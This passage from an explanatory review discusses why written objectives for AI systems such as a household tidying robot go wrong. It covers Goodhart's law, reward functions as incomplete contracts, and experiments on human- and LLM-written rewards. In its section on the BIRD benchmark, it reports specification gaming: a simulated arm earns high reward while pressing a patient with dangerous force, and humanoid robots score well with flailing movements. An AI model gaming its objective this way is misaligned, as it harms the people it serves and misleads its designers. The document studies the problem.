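The owner's loss in the table is small because quiet and care cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that optimisation can eventually push a person's welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. At least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world too far in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each further improvement in an attribute is worth less than the last. The result then holds whichever attributes the designer includes and however the robot searches. It also holds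 for a robot that learned its objective by watching its owner but failed to notice that the owner values quiet.

The most obvious reply is to limit the robot's effort. Stopping at the second row would leave the owner 4 points better off, but it is hard to know when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed how a person can help by updating the objective as the robot works. At each stage, the objective should include the attributes where a small improvement is worth most relative to the resources it uses. At the start of the example, these are floors and surfaces. Once all four levels reach 5, no attribute deserves priority and the person should stop the robot.

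People already do something similar when they give commands. An owner who says "Tidy the living room" is naming what most needs doing now, and can say something else once the room is tidy. But improvement is guaranteed only if the robot does not change the world too quickly for the person to respond, and does not sacrifice anything without using the freed resources for its objective. Without the second condition, the robot could do enormous damage for a tiny gain, and the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

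Another remedy is for the robot to hold constant everything the owner didn't mention. Any rise in its score is then a real gain for the owner, provided the score values the mentioned attributes correctly. Combining this with regular updates leads in theory to the best possible outcome, but in practice someone must still identify everything that should stay the same.

The amount of harm also depends on the kind of errors in the objective. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the gap between a measure and the real goal, and finds only a very weak form of the law when the errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. When extreme errors are more common, the law can become strong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that further optimisation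 becomes useless under the weak form and makes things worse under the strong form. For a tidying robot, a slightly wrong weight on noise is an ordinary error, while a very high score for clearing the room by throwing everything away would be an extreme one.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

People face much the same problem when they hire each other. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with a contract. Economists and lawyers have long known that contracts are almost never complete. Drafters cannot foresee every circumstance, and thinking through even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. They may be unable to describe some outcomes clearly, or to check afterwards whether they happened. Sometimes they leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas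 next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

Reward functions and contracts have gaps for similar reasons, but law and custom help fill the gaps in contracts. A worker paid a fixed amount for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. The contract has an implied term against breaking things, and a worker who ignores it may have to pay for the vase, lose the job, face criticism or feel guilty. A robot that maximises a reward for moving boxes has no such term in its objective, and none of these consequences affects its score unless somebody includes them.

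A rule against breaking vases still leaves out some of what the worker knows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment trauma patients urgently need, so nobody would care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will make their recovery less likely, the right choice changes again. People interpret the instruction by working out what their community would consider reasonable in the circumstances, which a robot can't do from a fixed list of norms.

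According to economic research on contracts, paying teachers by test results encourages them to neglect things that tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a robot's speed is easier to measure than its care with other people's belongings, so rewarding speed less than the owner values it could produce a better result overall.

But incomplete contracts usually work well enough, and people successfully hire cleaners with very short instructions. The comparison with contracts therefore supports the claim that an objective will have gaps, but not that the gaps must lead to disaster. It also predates modern language models, whose common knowledge can fill many of the gaps.

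Recent tests suggest that this help is still unreliable. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) gave language-model agents household tasks with constraints that they learned about only after breaking them. The agents often made plausible first plans but had difficulty revising them as the constraints accumulated, especially when these came from the user. The test left out errors of perception and movement, so the failures were in planning. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained versions learned to ask when it was unclear which contact a request referred to, whereas a hired cleaner who wasn't sure which box to move would normally ask.

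### What a single reward cannot express

An ordinary reward function can't express some preferences, even when the owner has thought of everything. Suppose the owner of the vase decides that no saving of time can justify any extra risk to it. To prevent the robot from taking a 2 per cent risk of breaking the vase to save six minutes, the penalty for breaking it must exceed 300 minutes of lost time. If the risk for the same saving is one in a million, the penalty must exceed six million minutes. The risk can always be smaller, so no finite penalty is large enough.

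In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied reward functions that give one number based only on the current situation and action. They proved that such a function can rank every way of behaving in the same order as a combination of several separate rewards only if that combination is a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out a strict ranking of priorities. It also rules out objectives with a threshold, such as reaching an acceptable level of safety and then working as fast as possible.

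The difficulty comes from an assumption about rational choice. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) sets out five conditions that preferences must meet for this kind of reward to represent them, four of which come from standard expected utility theory. One of the four, continuity, implies that a sufficiently small risk of something bad is worth taking for a definite gain, so a strict priority violates it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward cannot represent preferences that leave some outcomes unranked, as when a parent can't rank the loss of a child's drawing against damage to an heirloom.

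Another kind of wish can't be expressed by scoring each item separately, for a different reason. An owner might want letters and magazines kept apart, one on the desk and the other on the shelf, without minding which goes where. Suppose the robot earns *a* points for letters on the desk and *b* for letters on the shelf, and *c* for magazines on the desk and *d* for magazines on the shelf. The two acceptable arrangements earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two unacceptable ones earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs total *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable arrangements cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

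This is a household version of an example by Abel and colleagues, who also describe a machine on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. To find out how often a reward function can't express what is acceptable, they generated random sets of acceptable behaviours in tiny simulated worlds, usually with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, reward functions could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. An owner's wishes aren't random, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem would occur at home.

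There are good replies to these results. A reward function can handle the letters and magazines if the robot's description of the situation includes where it put the first pile, because the reward for the second pile can then depend on where the first one went. Abel and colleagues caution that rewards based on a long history are harder to learn from. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one of their counterexamples depends on what a machine would do in a situation it never reaches, which few owners would care about. If an owner will accept one fixed arrangement, there is always a reward function that makes that arrangement the best choice. Skalse and Abate respond that robots seldom find the best choice in complicated settings, so the reward must also rank the imperfect alternatives correctly.

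Designers can also replace a single reward with ranked priorities or hard constraints, and algorithms exist for both. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a ranked list of rewards keeps many of the convenient mathematical properties of a single reward, whereas the usual way of adding constraints does not. But every notation has gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that logical formulas about sequences of events can express an either-or task like the one with the letters, but cannot express some preferences that ordinary rewards can.

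Watching the owner doesn't avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate note that most methods of learning a reward from people also represent it as a single number based on the current situation. If the owner has a strict priority, such a method can only approximate it, no matter how long the robot watches.

### Which assumptions a home robot meets

The assumption of shared, limited resources clearly holds for a home robot, and its written objective will almost certainly omit something. The robot is much less likely to optimise without limit. If it has an hour to tidy a room and stops when the room is tidy, it may never get beyond the second row of the table. But the hour can understate how much optimisation has taken place if the manufacturer trained the robot on millions of simulated evenings before it arrived.

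Most household losses are also limited. The most a robot can do to a vase is break it, and someone can re-sort papers it has sorted badly. Fires and injuries can be much worse, and a robot doesn't have to be powerful to cause them. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) warns that a small perception error or a slight deviation in movement can cause catastrophic damage or injure someone in a home. Hard constraints make the most sense for these dangers, which manufacturers can anticipate without knowing the family.

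Whether people can react in time depends, as with Wiener's warning, on whether somebody is at home and how fast the robot acts.

Some wishes are easier to express when the robot will work in one known home. Skalse and Abate give the example of the instruction "always be able to return to the starting point". No ordinary reward function captures this in every possible environment, but a designer who knows the environment can list the places from which the robot could not return. In a flat, these might be a flight of stairs and a door that locks behind the robot. A manufacturer writing one objective for thousands of homes doesn't have this advantage. Abel and colleagues proved that even if a reward function can express a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them.

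Limiting what a robot can do is the most general protection against an incomplete objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable machine needs an astronomically detailed objective to avoid catastrophe. It also proves that if the machine's abilities are limited enough, some imperfect objective will improve on the present situation, however little the designer can communicate about what people want. For example, a robot that can only vacuum needs very little information about the family's papers, but if it could also pick up and shred them, the same short objective would be much riskier.

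## Experiments in which people and language models wrote the objective

The formal arguments give reasons why a written objective can go wrong, but they don't measure how often people write a faulty one. To measure that, researchers need a task for which they already know the right behaviour. They ask someone to write an objective for the task, work out the best behaviour under that objective, and check whether it matches the right behaviour. Most of these tasks are much smaller than tidying a room.

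### A reward function with four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning. The task used a small simulated grid called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner, water in another and walls blocking some routes. A simulated machine, usually called an agent, has 200 steps and can move one square, eat or drink on each. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

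The participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest correct answer just restates the aim:

| Agent's condition | Simplest correct reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant's numbers look reasonable, and they work when the food is close to the water. On a rough calculation, if the food is three steps away, an agent that walks to it, eats until it is thirsty and walks back to drink earns about 0.62 points per step, compared with about 0.45 for an agent that never leaves the water. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives, and walking earns only about 0.38, so the best plan is to stay by the water and never eat.

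Sixteen of the 30 participants (53 per cent) submitted a reward function that failed for at least one placement of the food and water. Twenty-five of the 30 reward functions led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Participants also did better on a smaller grid, which the researchers introduced after watching the first 12 people struggle. The success rate rose from 4 in 12 to 10 in 18.

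Some participants may never have seen the food and water in opposite corners, the placement in which their objectives failed. The program moved them at random each time a participant trained a new agent, and four of the twelve possible placements use opposite corners. If all twelve were equally likely, a participant who trained only the required three agents had about a 30 per cent chance of seeing none of those four. The owner of a tidying robot could likewise miss a situation in which the objective fails if no guests came during the trial week and the baby slept somewhere else.

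The researchers asked participants to think aloud, which revealed a common mistake. Most participants (83 per cent) scored each condition by how good it was. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being both is worst, so it gets −1. But the agent maximises its total score over all 200 steps, so a modest score that it can collect repeatedly may be worth more than a high one at the end of a long walk. For the same reason, a robot that earns points for a charged battery may never leave its charger. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that the agent maximises the total.

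The researchers told participants the aim, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted. Participants could have written that aim down directly, and every learning algorithm on offer could have learned from it. Yet 97 per cent added extra rewards or penalties as hints, such as points for not being thirsty. Practitioners have reason to add such hints in larger tasks, where an agent may almost never reach the one thing that earns a reward, but in the grid the hints mostly created new ways to fail. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people choose the wrong numbers for a known aim, but it provides little evidence about whether they forget considerations or lack settled priorities.

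The "experts" were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates, and each had an hour. A company's engineers would have more time and could check one another's work, but their task would also be harder.

Booth and colleagues also found that people adjusted the reward function to suit one learning algorithm or its settings, a problem they call overfitting. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and settled on one that worked at least in the easier placements, 15 (68 per cent) had rejected a version that did much better with a standard algorithm. One participant abandoned reward values that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger, out of a million training steps, for values that gave about 1,000. The count of 15 is generous, because it includes anyone who rejected a version that did clearly better with just one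 of three algorithms.

A larger computer experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed how strongly the agents discounted later rewards and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A carefully tuned reward function could therefore stop working after a manufacturer updated its robots' learning software, even if the home and the owner's wishes stayed the same.

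### Reward functions for self-driving cars

In a survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 research papers on training self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail. All eight teams that described how they designed the reward had used trial and error.

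The reviewers devised simple tests that don't require training a car. One compares staying parked with driving well for half the journey and then crashing. Nine of the reward functions contained enough detail for this test, and seven of those gave the drive that crashed a higher total reward than staying parked.

The other two did badly on a test of how much crash risk they allowed. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −300 for crashing. Driving then scores higher on average than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below 25 per cent. Knox and colleagues worked out the corresponding threshold for each of the nine reward functions and compared it with accident statistics. Even the strictest would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver has.

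The researchers who chose these numbers obviously knew that a crash is worse than a parked car. They wrote their reward functions for research, one of them for a racing game, and they had a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. If the penalty is heavy, a car that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves, so that the final reward function reflects the real priority.

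In 13 of the 19 papers, the objective scored how the car drove as well as the results, for example by adding points for staying in the middle of the lane or subtracting them for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes applies even when the car moves over to give a pedestrian more room.

The same tests would suit a household robot. An owner who can't say how many minutes a vase is worth can still say whether it would be better for the robot to stay on its charger or to clear half the table and then break the vase. If the reward function ranks these outcomes differently, somebody can correct it before the robot moves.

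### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people without training in AI find goals easier to write than reward functions. It used three simulated tasks, in which one robot carried a suitcase, another stacked blocks, and a self-driving car had to collect a passenger and keep its battery charged. Fifteen people watched a video of each task and then wrote an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward function. For the goal, they selected facts from a list, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". For the reward function, they filled in a grid with points for taking particular actions while particular facts were true.

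The researchers followed up with two smaller or simpler versions:

| Version | Participants | Objectives of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed when facts stopped being true | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, points for facts without actions | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Goals scored low in the first version mainly because participants mistakenly included things that were true during the task but not at the end. No plan can satisfy a goal that requires the robot to be holding the suitcase and the suitcase to be on the floor. Once the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, most people got the goals right. With only five people in that version, the exact percentages mean little, but such a large change suggests that the original low score was due more to how the researchers explained the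 task than to any fixed limit on what people can specify.

Participants also put too much into their objectives far more often than too little. In the original version, 16 of the 45 reward functions were correct but contained more numbers than necessary, while four were correct but underspecified. In both follow-ups, every correct objective contained more than it needed. Among the wrong goals in the original version, 75 per cent included facts that didn't belong, and hardly any merely left something out.

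This result differs from the usual account, in which people forget to mention the vase. However, each task had only six or seven facts, all shown on the screen, so nobody could forget a listed consideration or think of one that the researchers had missed. The result is more relevant to checklists. If a robot's app showed its owner all ten considerations for the living room, the owner would probably omit fewer of them but might tick several that don't matter, or two that can't both hold.

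Extra requirements are often harmless, but they can stop a robot from finding a better way to do the job. If an owner asks for the papers in a neat pile on the desk, the robot can't put them in the drawer, which would have kept the medical letter private.

People strongly preferred writing goals to writing reward functions, even though they were no better at it. In the original version, they took 82 seconds on average to write a goal and 149 to write a reward function, and 87 per cent found goals easier.

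Reading an objective was much easier than writing one. Another 15 people saw a finished goal or reward function and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for rewards. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for writing, because guessing would give 33 per cent and the researchers had made sure that the objective was correct. Still, the difference suggests that a robot could usefully show its owner what it is about to do under the current objective, and let the owner correct that.

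### Ways to make the writing easier

Much of the difficulty in setting weights is that they must suit many situations at once. A change that keeps a robot's arm clear of a vase in one room may send it too close to somebody's head in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward function for each situation and used software to combine them. The software adapts a method called inverse reward design. It uses the separate sets of weights as evidence to look for a common set that would give a high score to the behaviour the person chose in each situation.

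In one experiment, 60 people used four sliders to set how much weight a simulated robot arm gave to its distance from a table, a vase, a person's head and the person's torso as it moved. In another, 30 people set weights for crossing different kinds of terrain on a grid. Averaged over both experiments, working on one situation at a time took 51 per cent less time than working on all of them together. It also made the robot's shortfall from the best possible score in new situations 70 per cent smaller.

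In further experiments on the grid, which had five kinds of terrain, the advantage was clearest when each situation contained three or four of them. Both methods were easy with only two kinds, and a situation with all five was as complicated as the whole problem. The method saved a significant amount of time with five situations but not with three, seven or nine, though its results were still better.

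This approach seems to suit a home, where a sleeping baby, dinner guests, loose papers and a low battery rarely coincide. But the software assumes that all the answers reflect one set of weights. If noise matters only while the baby sleeps, somebody has to make "noise while the baby is asleep" a separate consideration, or the software will look for a compromise that suits neither the sleeping baby nor the waking one.

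Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the path the arm should take. The participants had to find weights that reproduced it, and never had to decide how close a robot should come to a person's head.

Another kind of help is a score that tells designers how well their reward function matches somebody's judgement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call theirs the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of behaviours and says which is better, and the software checks which one earns more under the reward function. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

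(agreements − disagreements) ÷ number of pairs

It runs from −1, when the two disagree about every pair, to 1, when they agree about all of them.

For example, suppose a self-driving car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A drive with a 10 per cent chance of a crash averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so it ranks above staying parked, although most people would prefer the car to stay parked. The four possibilities (a safe trip, the risky drive, staying parked and a certain crash) make six pairs. The reward function orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

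Eleven practitioners who used reinforcement learning in their research tried the coefficient on Hungry-Thirsty. They saw two reward functions at a time and were asked to pick the one that would train the better agent. Without the coefficient, they chose correctly only 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With it, they chose correctly 93 per cent of the time.

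Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set a reward function's eight weights from scratch. The task was Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Agents trained on the participants' final weights landed on the target in 63 per cent of attempts if the participants had seen the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and in 20 per cent if they had not.

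The second group had only five members, and the uncertainty in their result is as large as the result itself. The figures would be the same if one person had succeeded completely and the other four had failed. The experiment makes a real benefit plausible but doesn't establish its size. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it, and few owners would make that many adjustments for a robot vacuum cleaner.

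Somebody also has to judge the behaviours before the coefficient can be calculated. In the 2025 experiment the ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it was always right. In 2026 one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips by hand. An owner would have to do the same kind of work, though comparing two clips is easier than assigning a number to noise.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) try to cover the whole process of turning a plain-language description into a set of weights. The designer begins by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. For example, someone who wants a car to avoid traffic and roadworks really wants to save time. For a home robot, "don't vacuum after six" may mean "don't wake the baby". The designer then chooses a measurement for each underlying objective, such as the noise level in the baby's room,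 and removes measurements that duplicate one another.

The software works out the weights by asking the owner to choose between pairs of outcomes, so the owner never has to name a number. Each answer rules out some of the remaining possibilities. In the earlier living-room example, an owner who prefers the brush to the vacuum cleaner must give noise a weight of at least 0.6. The software could then ask about an imaginary vacuum cleaner that makes the same noise but removes 11 units of dirt instead of 10. If the owner would choose that one over the brush, the weight is at most 0.8, so the two answers together place it between 0.6 and 0.8.

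With more considerations, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights, so the method looks practical. But it assumes every answer is correct. If a tired owner answers one question wrongly, the software permanently discards the correct weights. Shi and Knox proved results about their method's efficiency but did not test it on people, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

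### Language models as authors

The owner can also describe the job in ordinary words and let a language model write the numbers. In an early version of this idea, *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a user described the behaviour they wanted or gave a few examples, and GPT-3 judged whether each attempt by the machine matched. Its answers served as the reward, so it didn't have to write a formula. In a small and fairly undemanding trial, ten users rated a negotiating program trained this way as closer to their wishes than one trained for a different objective.

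Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented in 2024, has a language model write the reward function as computer code. It repeats a cycle:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, and writes a batch of different reward functions.
2. The system trains a separate agent on each one.
3. It measures how well each agent does the task and keeps the reward function that produced the best one.
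4. It gives the model a summary of how each part of that reward function changed during training, and the model writes an improved batch.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, reports one round of a run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for making a robot arm press a button. The best produced an agent that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. The model then revised the best function, using information about its separate rewards for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred.

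This is still trial and error, but a computer can make far more attempts than a person. The resulting reward functions typically score far better than ones written by people, according to the same October 2026 paper. The paper also introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs Eureka and similar systems under equal conditions. In most cases a full search trained 40 agents, and the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. The researchers tested 30 design choices, some taken from these systems and some their own, and only four clearly helped. They then combined a few simple choices into two new systems, which ranked first and second over 21 tasks.

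All these rankings depend on the benchmarks' own measures of success, which people wrote. The researchers watched videos of the trained machines to see whether a high score meant good behaviour. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. It earned at least 75 per cent of the reward available under the benchmark's reward function, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

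The benchmark's reward function includes terms for contact force, but a dangerous robot could still score well. The behaviour did poorly on a second score in the benchmark, which was meant to represent the patient's preferences. The obvious remedy is a hard constraint on force, and an international standard for robots that work near people already sets out what the body can tolerate.

Two other tasks required a simulated humanoid robot to walk or crawl. The researchers looked at 67 policies, the ways of acting that the robot had learned. Nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with limbs flailing wildly. To check whether the training was to blame, the researchers programmed two movements by hand. In one the robot hopped along facing backwards, and in the other it rocked on the spot. Both earned similar rewards. This is specification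 gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective while missing its purpose.

The low-scoring robots moved just as strangely. Of 73 ratings for these two tasks, 70 gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness. High scores therefore didn't cause the odd movements, but they didn't identify a robot that walked normally either. The robots did better on other tasks. Across the whole study, raters thought the task was more or less completed in 75 clips, and only 11 of those looked very unnatural.

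The only two raters were both authors of the paper. Their marks had a correlation of 0.83 for whether the robot had completed the task and 0.54 for whether it had done so in a natural way. This fits the idea that people find it harder to agree on how a job is done than on its result, which would matter in a household where one person likes the cushions straight and another doesn't care. But both raters had seen only 24 of the clips marked for completion and 17 of those marked for naturalness, and they gave exactly the same mark more often for naturalness (53 per cent of those clips) than for completion (42 per cent), which points the other way.

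Some important things were also hard to see in the videos. On patient-care tasks, the correlation between the raters' completion marks and the benchmark's score was only 0.36, partly because a video doesn't show how hard an arm is pressing. A language model that judged the videos had similar trouble, and was least accurate on the machines that performed best. It also marked some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome completely, and the problem was found only when a person looked at them.

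Any current language model can explain that scratching an itch shouldn't hurt. Writing that into a reward function is a separate skill, because the function must still favour painless scratching after a learning algorithm has tried thousands of ways to raise its score. Most task descriptions also state the result without saying how the robot should achieve it, so a model that writes a reward function from one has to fill in the rest itself. Using a language model spares people the arithmetic that so many got wrong in Hungry-Thirsty, but somebody still has to notice when the resulting behaviour is wrong.

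### From a grid to a living room

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answer, so they could count how many people found it, change one thing and count again. In this way, they found that a clearer video improved people's goals and that working on one situation at a time improved their weights.

The percentages don't transfer to a home. Most of the errors in the grid came from one mistaken idea about how rewards add up, which can make all the numbers wrong at once and which a short lesson might correct. Because the errors weren't independent, the fact that 47 per cent of people got four numbers right doesn't imply that each number had about an 83 per cent chance of being right, or that about 15 per cent of people would succeed with the ten considerations in the living room.

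The number of weights is also a poor measure of difficulty. Ratner and colleagues found that people worked faster when a wide range of weights gave the right behaviour in every situation. In the living-room example, any weight on noise between 0.6 and 7 makes the robot choose the brush, so an owner could be off by a factor of ten and still get the right result. Setting weights for a home where most choices are like this would be easier than for a grid with four numbers that have to balance precisely. It would be much harder if small differences in weight decided whether the robot woke the baby.

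Writing an objective for the home is also harder because the robot faces far more situations than the twelve placements of food and water, and those situations keep changing. Nobody provides a complete list of facts, and the owner has no official measure for checking afterwards whether the objective was right.

An owner also has some advantages over the participants in Hungry-Thirsty, who had one hour and could not revise their answers later. The owner can correct the robot over many evenings, and the manufacturer can write the numbers instead, using trained staff and thousands of simulated homes.

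The largest gap is that a robot's owner has to decide on the aim as well as express it, whereas these experiments gave participants the aim. Booth and colleagues told people the aim, Rani and colleagues and Ratner and colleagues showed them the finished behaviour, and Muslimani and colleagues gave them somebody else's preferences to match. This made the answers easy to mark, but the experiments tested only whether people could express an aim they had been given.

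## What psychology and surveys say about people's knowledge of their own priorities

An owner who has to both choose a robot's aim and express it may have clear priorities but report them badly, or may have no clear priorities to report. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tried to distinguish these problems by comparing what people say matters to them with what their decisions suggest.

The usual method is judgement analysis. A researcher shows somebody a long series of cases that differ in several respects, asks for a judgement on each, and calculates the weights that best reproduce those judgements. The person separately says how much each consideration counted. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe the technique as a way to bring out the consistent policy beneath a person's inconsistent judgements, so it assumes that such a policy exists.

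### Doctors who thought they considered more than they did

In an early study, *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968), two stockbrokers rated the prospects of shares from 11 facts about each company. Slovic thought that showing experts the models fitted to their judgements could give them insight into their own thinking. By 1971, when he and Sarah Lichtenstein published their review, *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches*, there were several hundred studies of how people use information in judgements. Those that tested self-insight tended to find that people relied mainly on a few considerations but believed they were using many, and overrated the importance of the minor ones.

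Family doctors in and around Plymouth, in England, later showed the pattern clearly. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, gave 35 of them 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts, and asked how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards the doctors rated how much each fact had influenced them. Here are four of the 13:

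| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose decisions clearly showed this (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 |

Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a fact, but less reliable when they said they had used one. Some of the gap may exist because 130 cases are too few to detect a small influence reliably, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from 31 doctors to 7.

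A household robot that took such statements at face value would give weight to too many things, as Rani and colleagues' participants did when they wrote goals. But it isn't obvious that the robot should copy the decisions instead. Family history does raise the risk of heart disease, and Evans and colleagues thought the doctors knew this but found 13 facts too many to combine in their heads. The researchers recommended written guidelines and aids for assessing risk. If they were right, the doctors' stated policy was closer than their decisions to what the doctors wanted. The same could be true of an owner who says privacy matters but leaves medical letters on the sofa, or of drivers who want an automated car to drive differently from how they drive.

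*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes thirty doctors who chose which information to look at before making each decision. The weights they later reported resembled what they had looked at, not what had affected the decision, which suggests that stated weights may reflect what people pay attention to. An owner might likewise overrate the vase because they glance at it whenever they tidy, even if it seldom changes what they do.

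In her thesis on doctors' decisions, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) examined why the policies doctors described did not match those inferred from their decisions. She tested and rejected the explanation that doctors know their own policies but cannot put them into words. She also rejected the idea that the mismatch came from fitting a weighted sum to decisions that doctors made in some other way.

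Other researchers were less sure about that second point. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, pointed out that these studies compare two reconstructions of a decision, one by a statistician and one by the person who made it, and either could be wrong when they disagree. Both of Slovic's stockbrokers, for example, often let the importance of one fact depend on another, which a plain weighted sum cannot capture. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* reports that where people described their own policy as roughly a weighted sum, their stated weights predicted much the same judgements as statistically fitted weights. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), argued more broadly that poor tests of awareness had led psychologists to exaggerate unconscious influences on decisions.

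### Renters and film viewers who knew their own weights

People often take shortcuts when choosing, such as deciding on one consideration alone, but earlier researchers had assumed in their statistics that everyone adds up weighted considerations. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this by fitting several decision methods to each person's choices and using whichever fitted best. By this measure, only 40 per cent of participants used the full weighted sum.

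Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then used sliding scales to report how much weight they had given each feature. Each person's correlation between these reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

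These figures are higher than most decision scientists expected. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three guessed as high as 0.80, and the senior academics were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32.

People were worse at saying how they had combined the features. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified exactly which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. For a robot, how the features are combined matters as much as their weights, because a robot that puts quiet strictly first can behave differently from one that gives quiet a large weight.

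Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed each one all of a single participant's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they estimated that person's weights. The participants were more accurate about their own weights, even though they were not paid for accuracy. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films.

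This result shows only that people know more about themselves than other people can work out by watching them, not that asking works better than watching in general. The researchers treated the weights that a computer had fitted to the choices as the truth, so no one's report could have scored better than the computer's weights. The computer also had 100 choices in which the features varied by design, and a robot in a living room would need a long time to observe an equally informative set.

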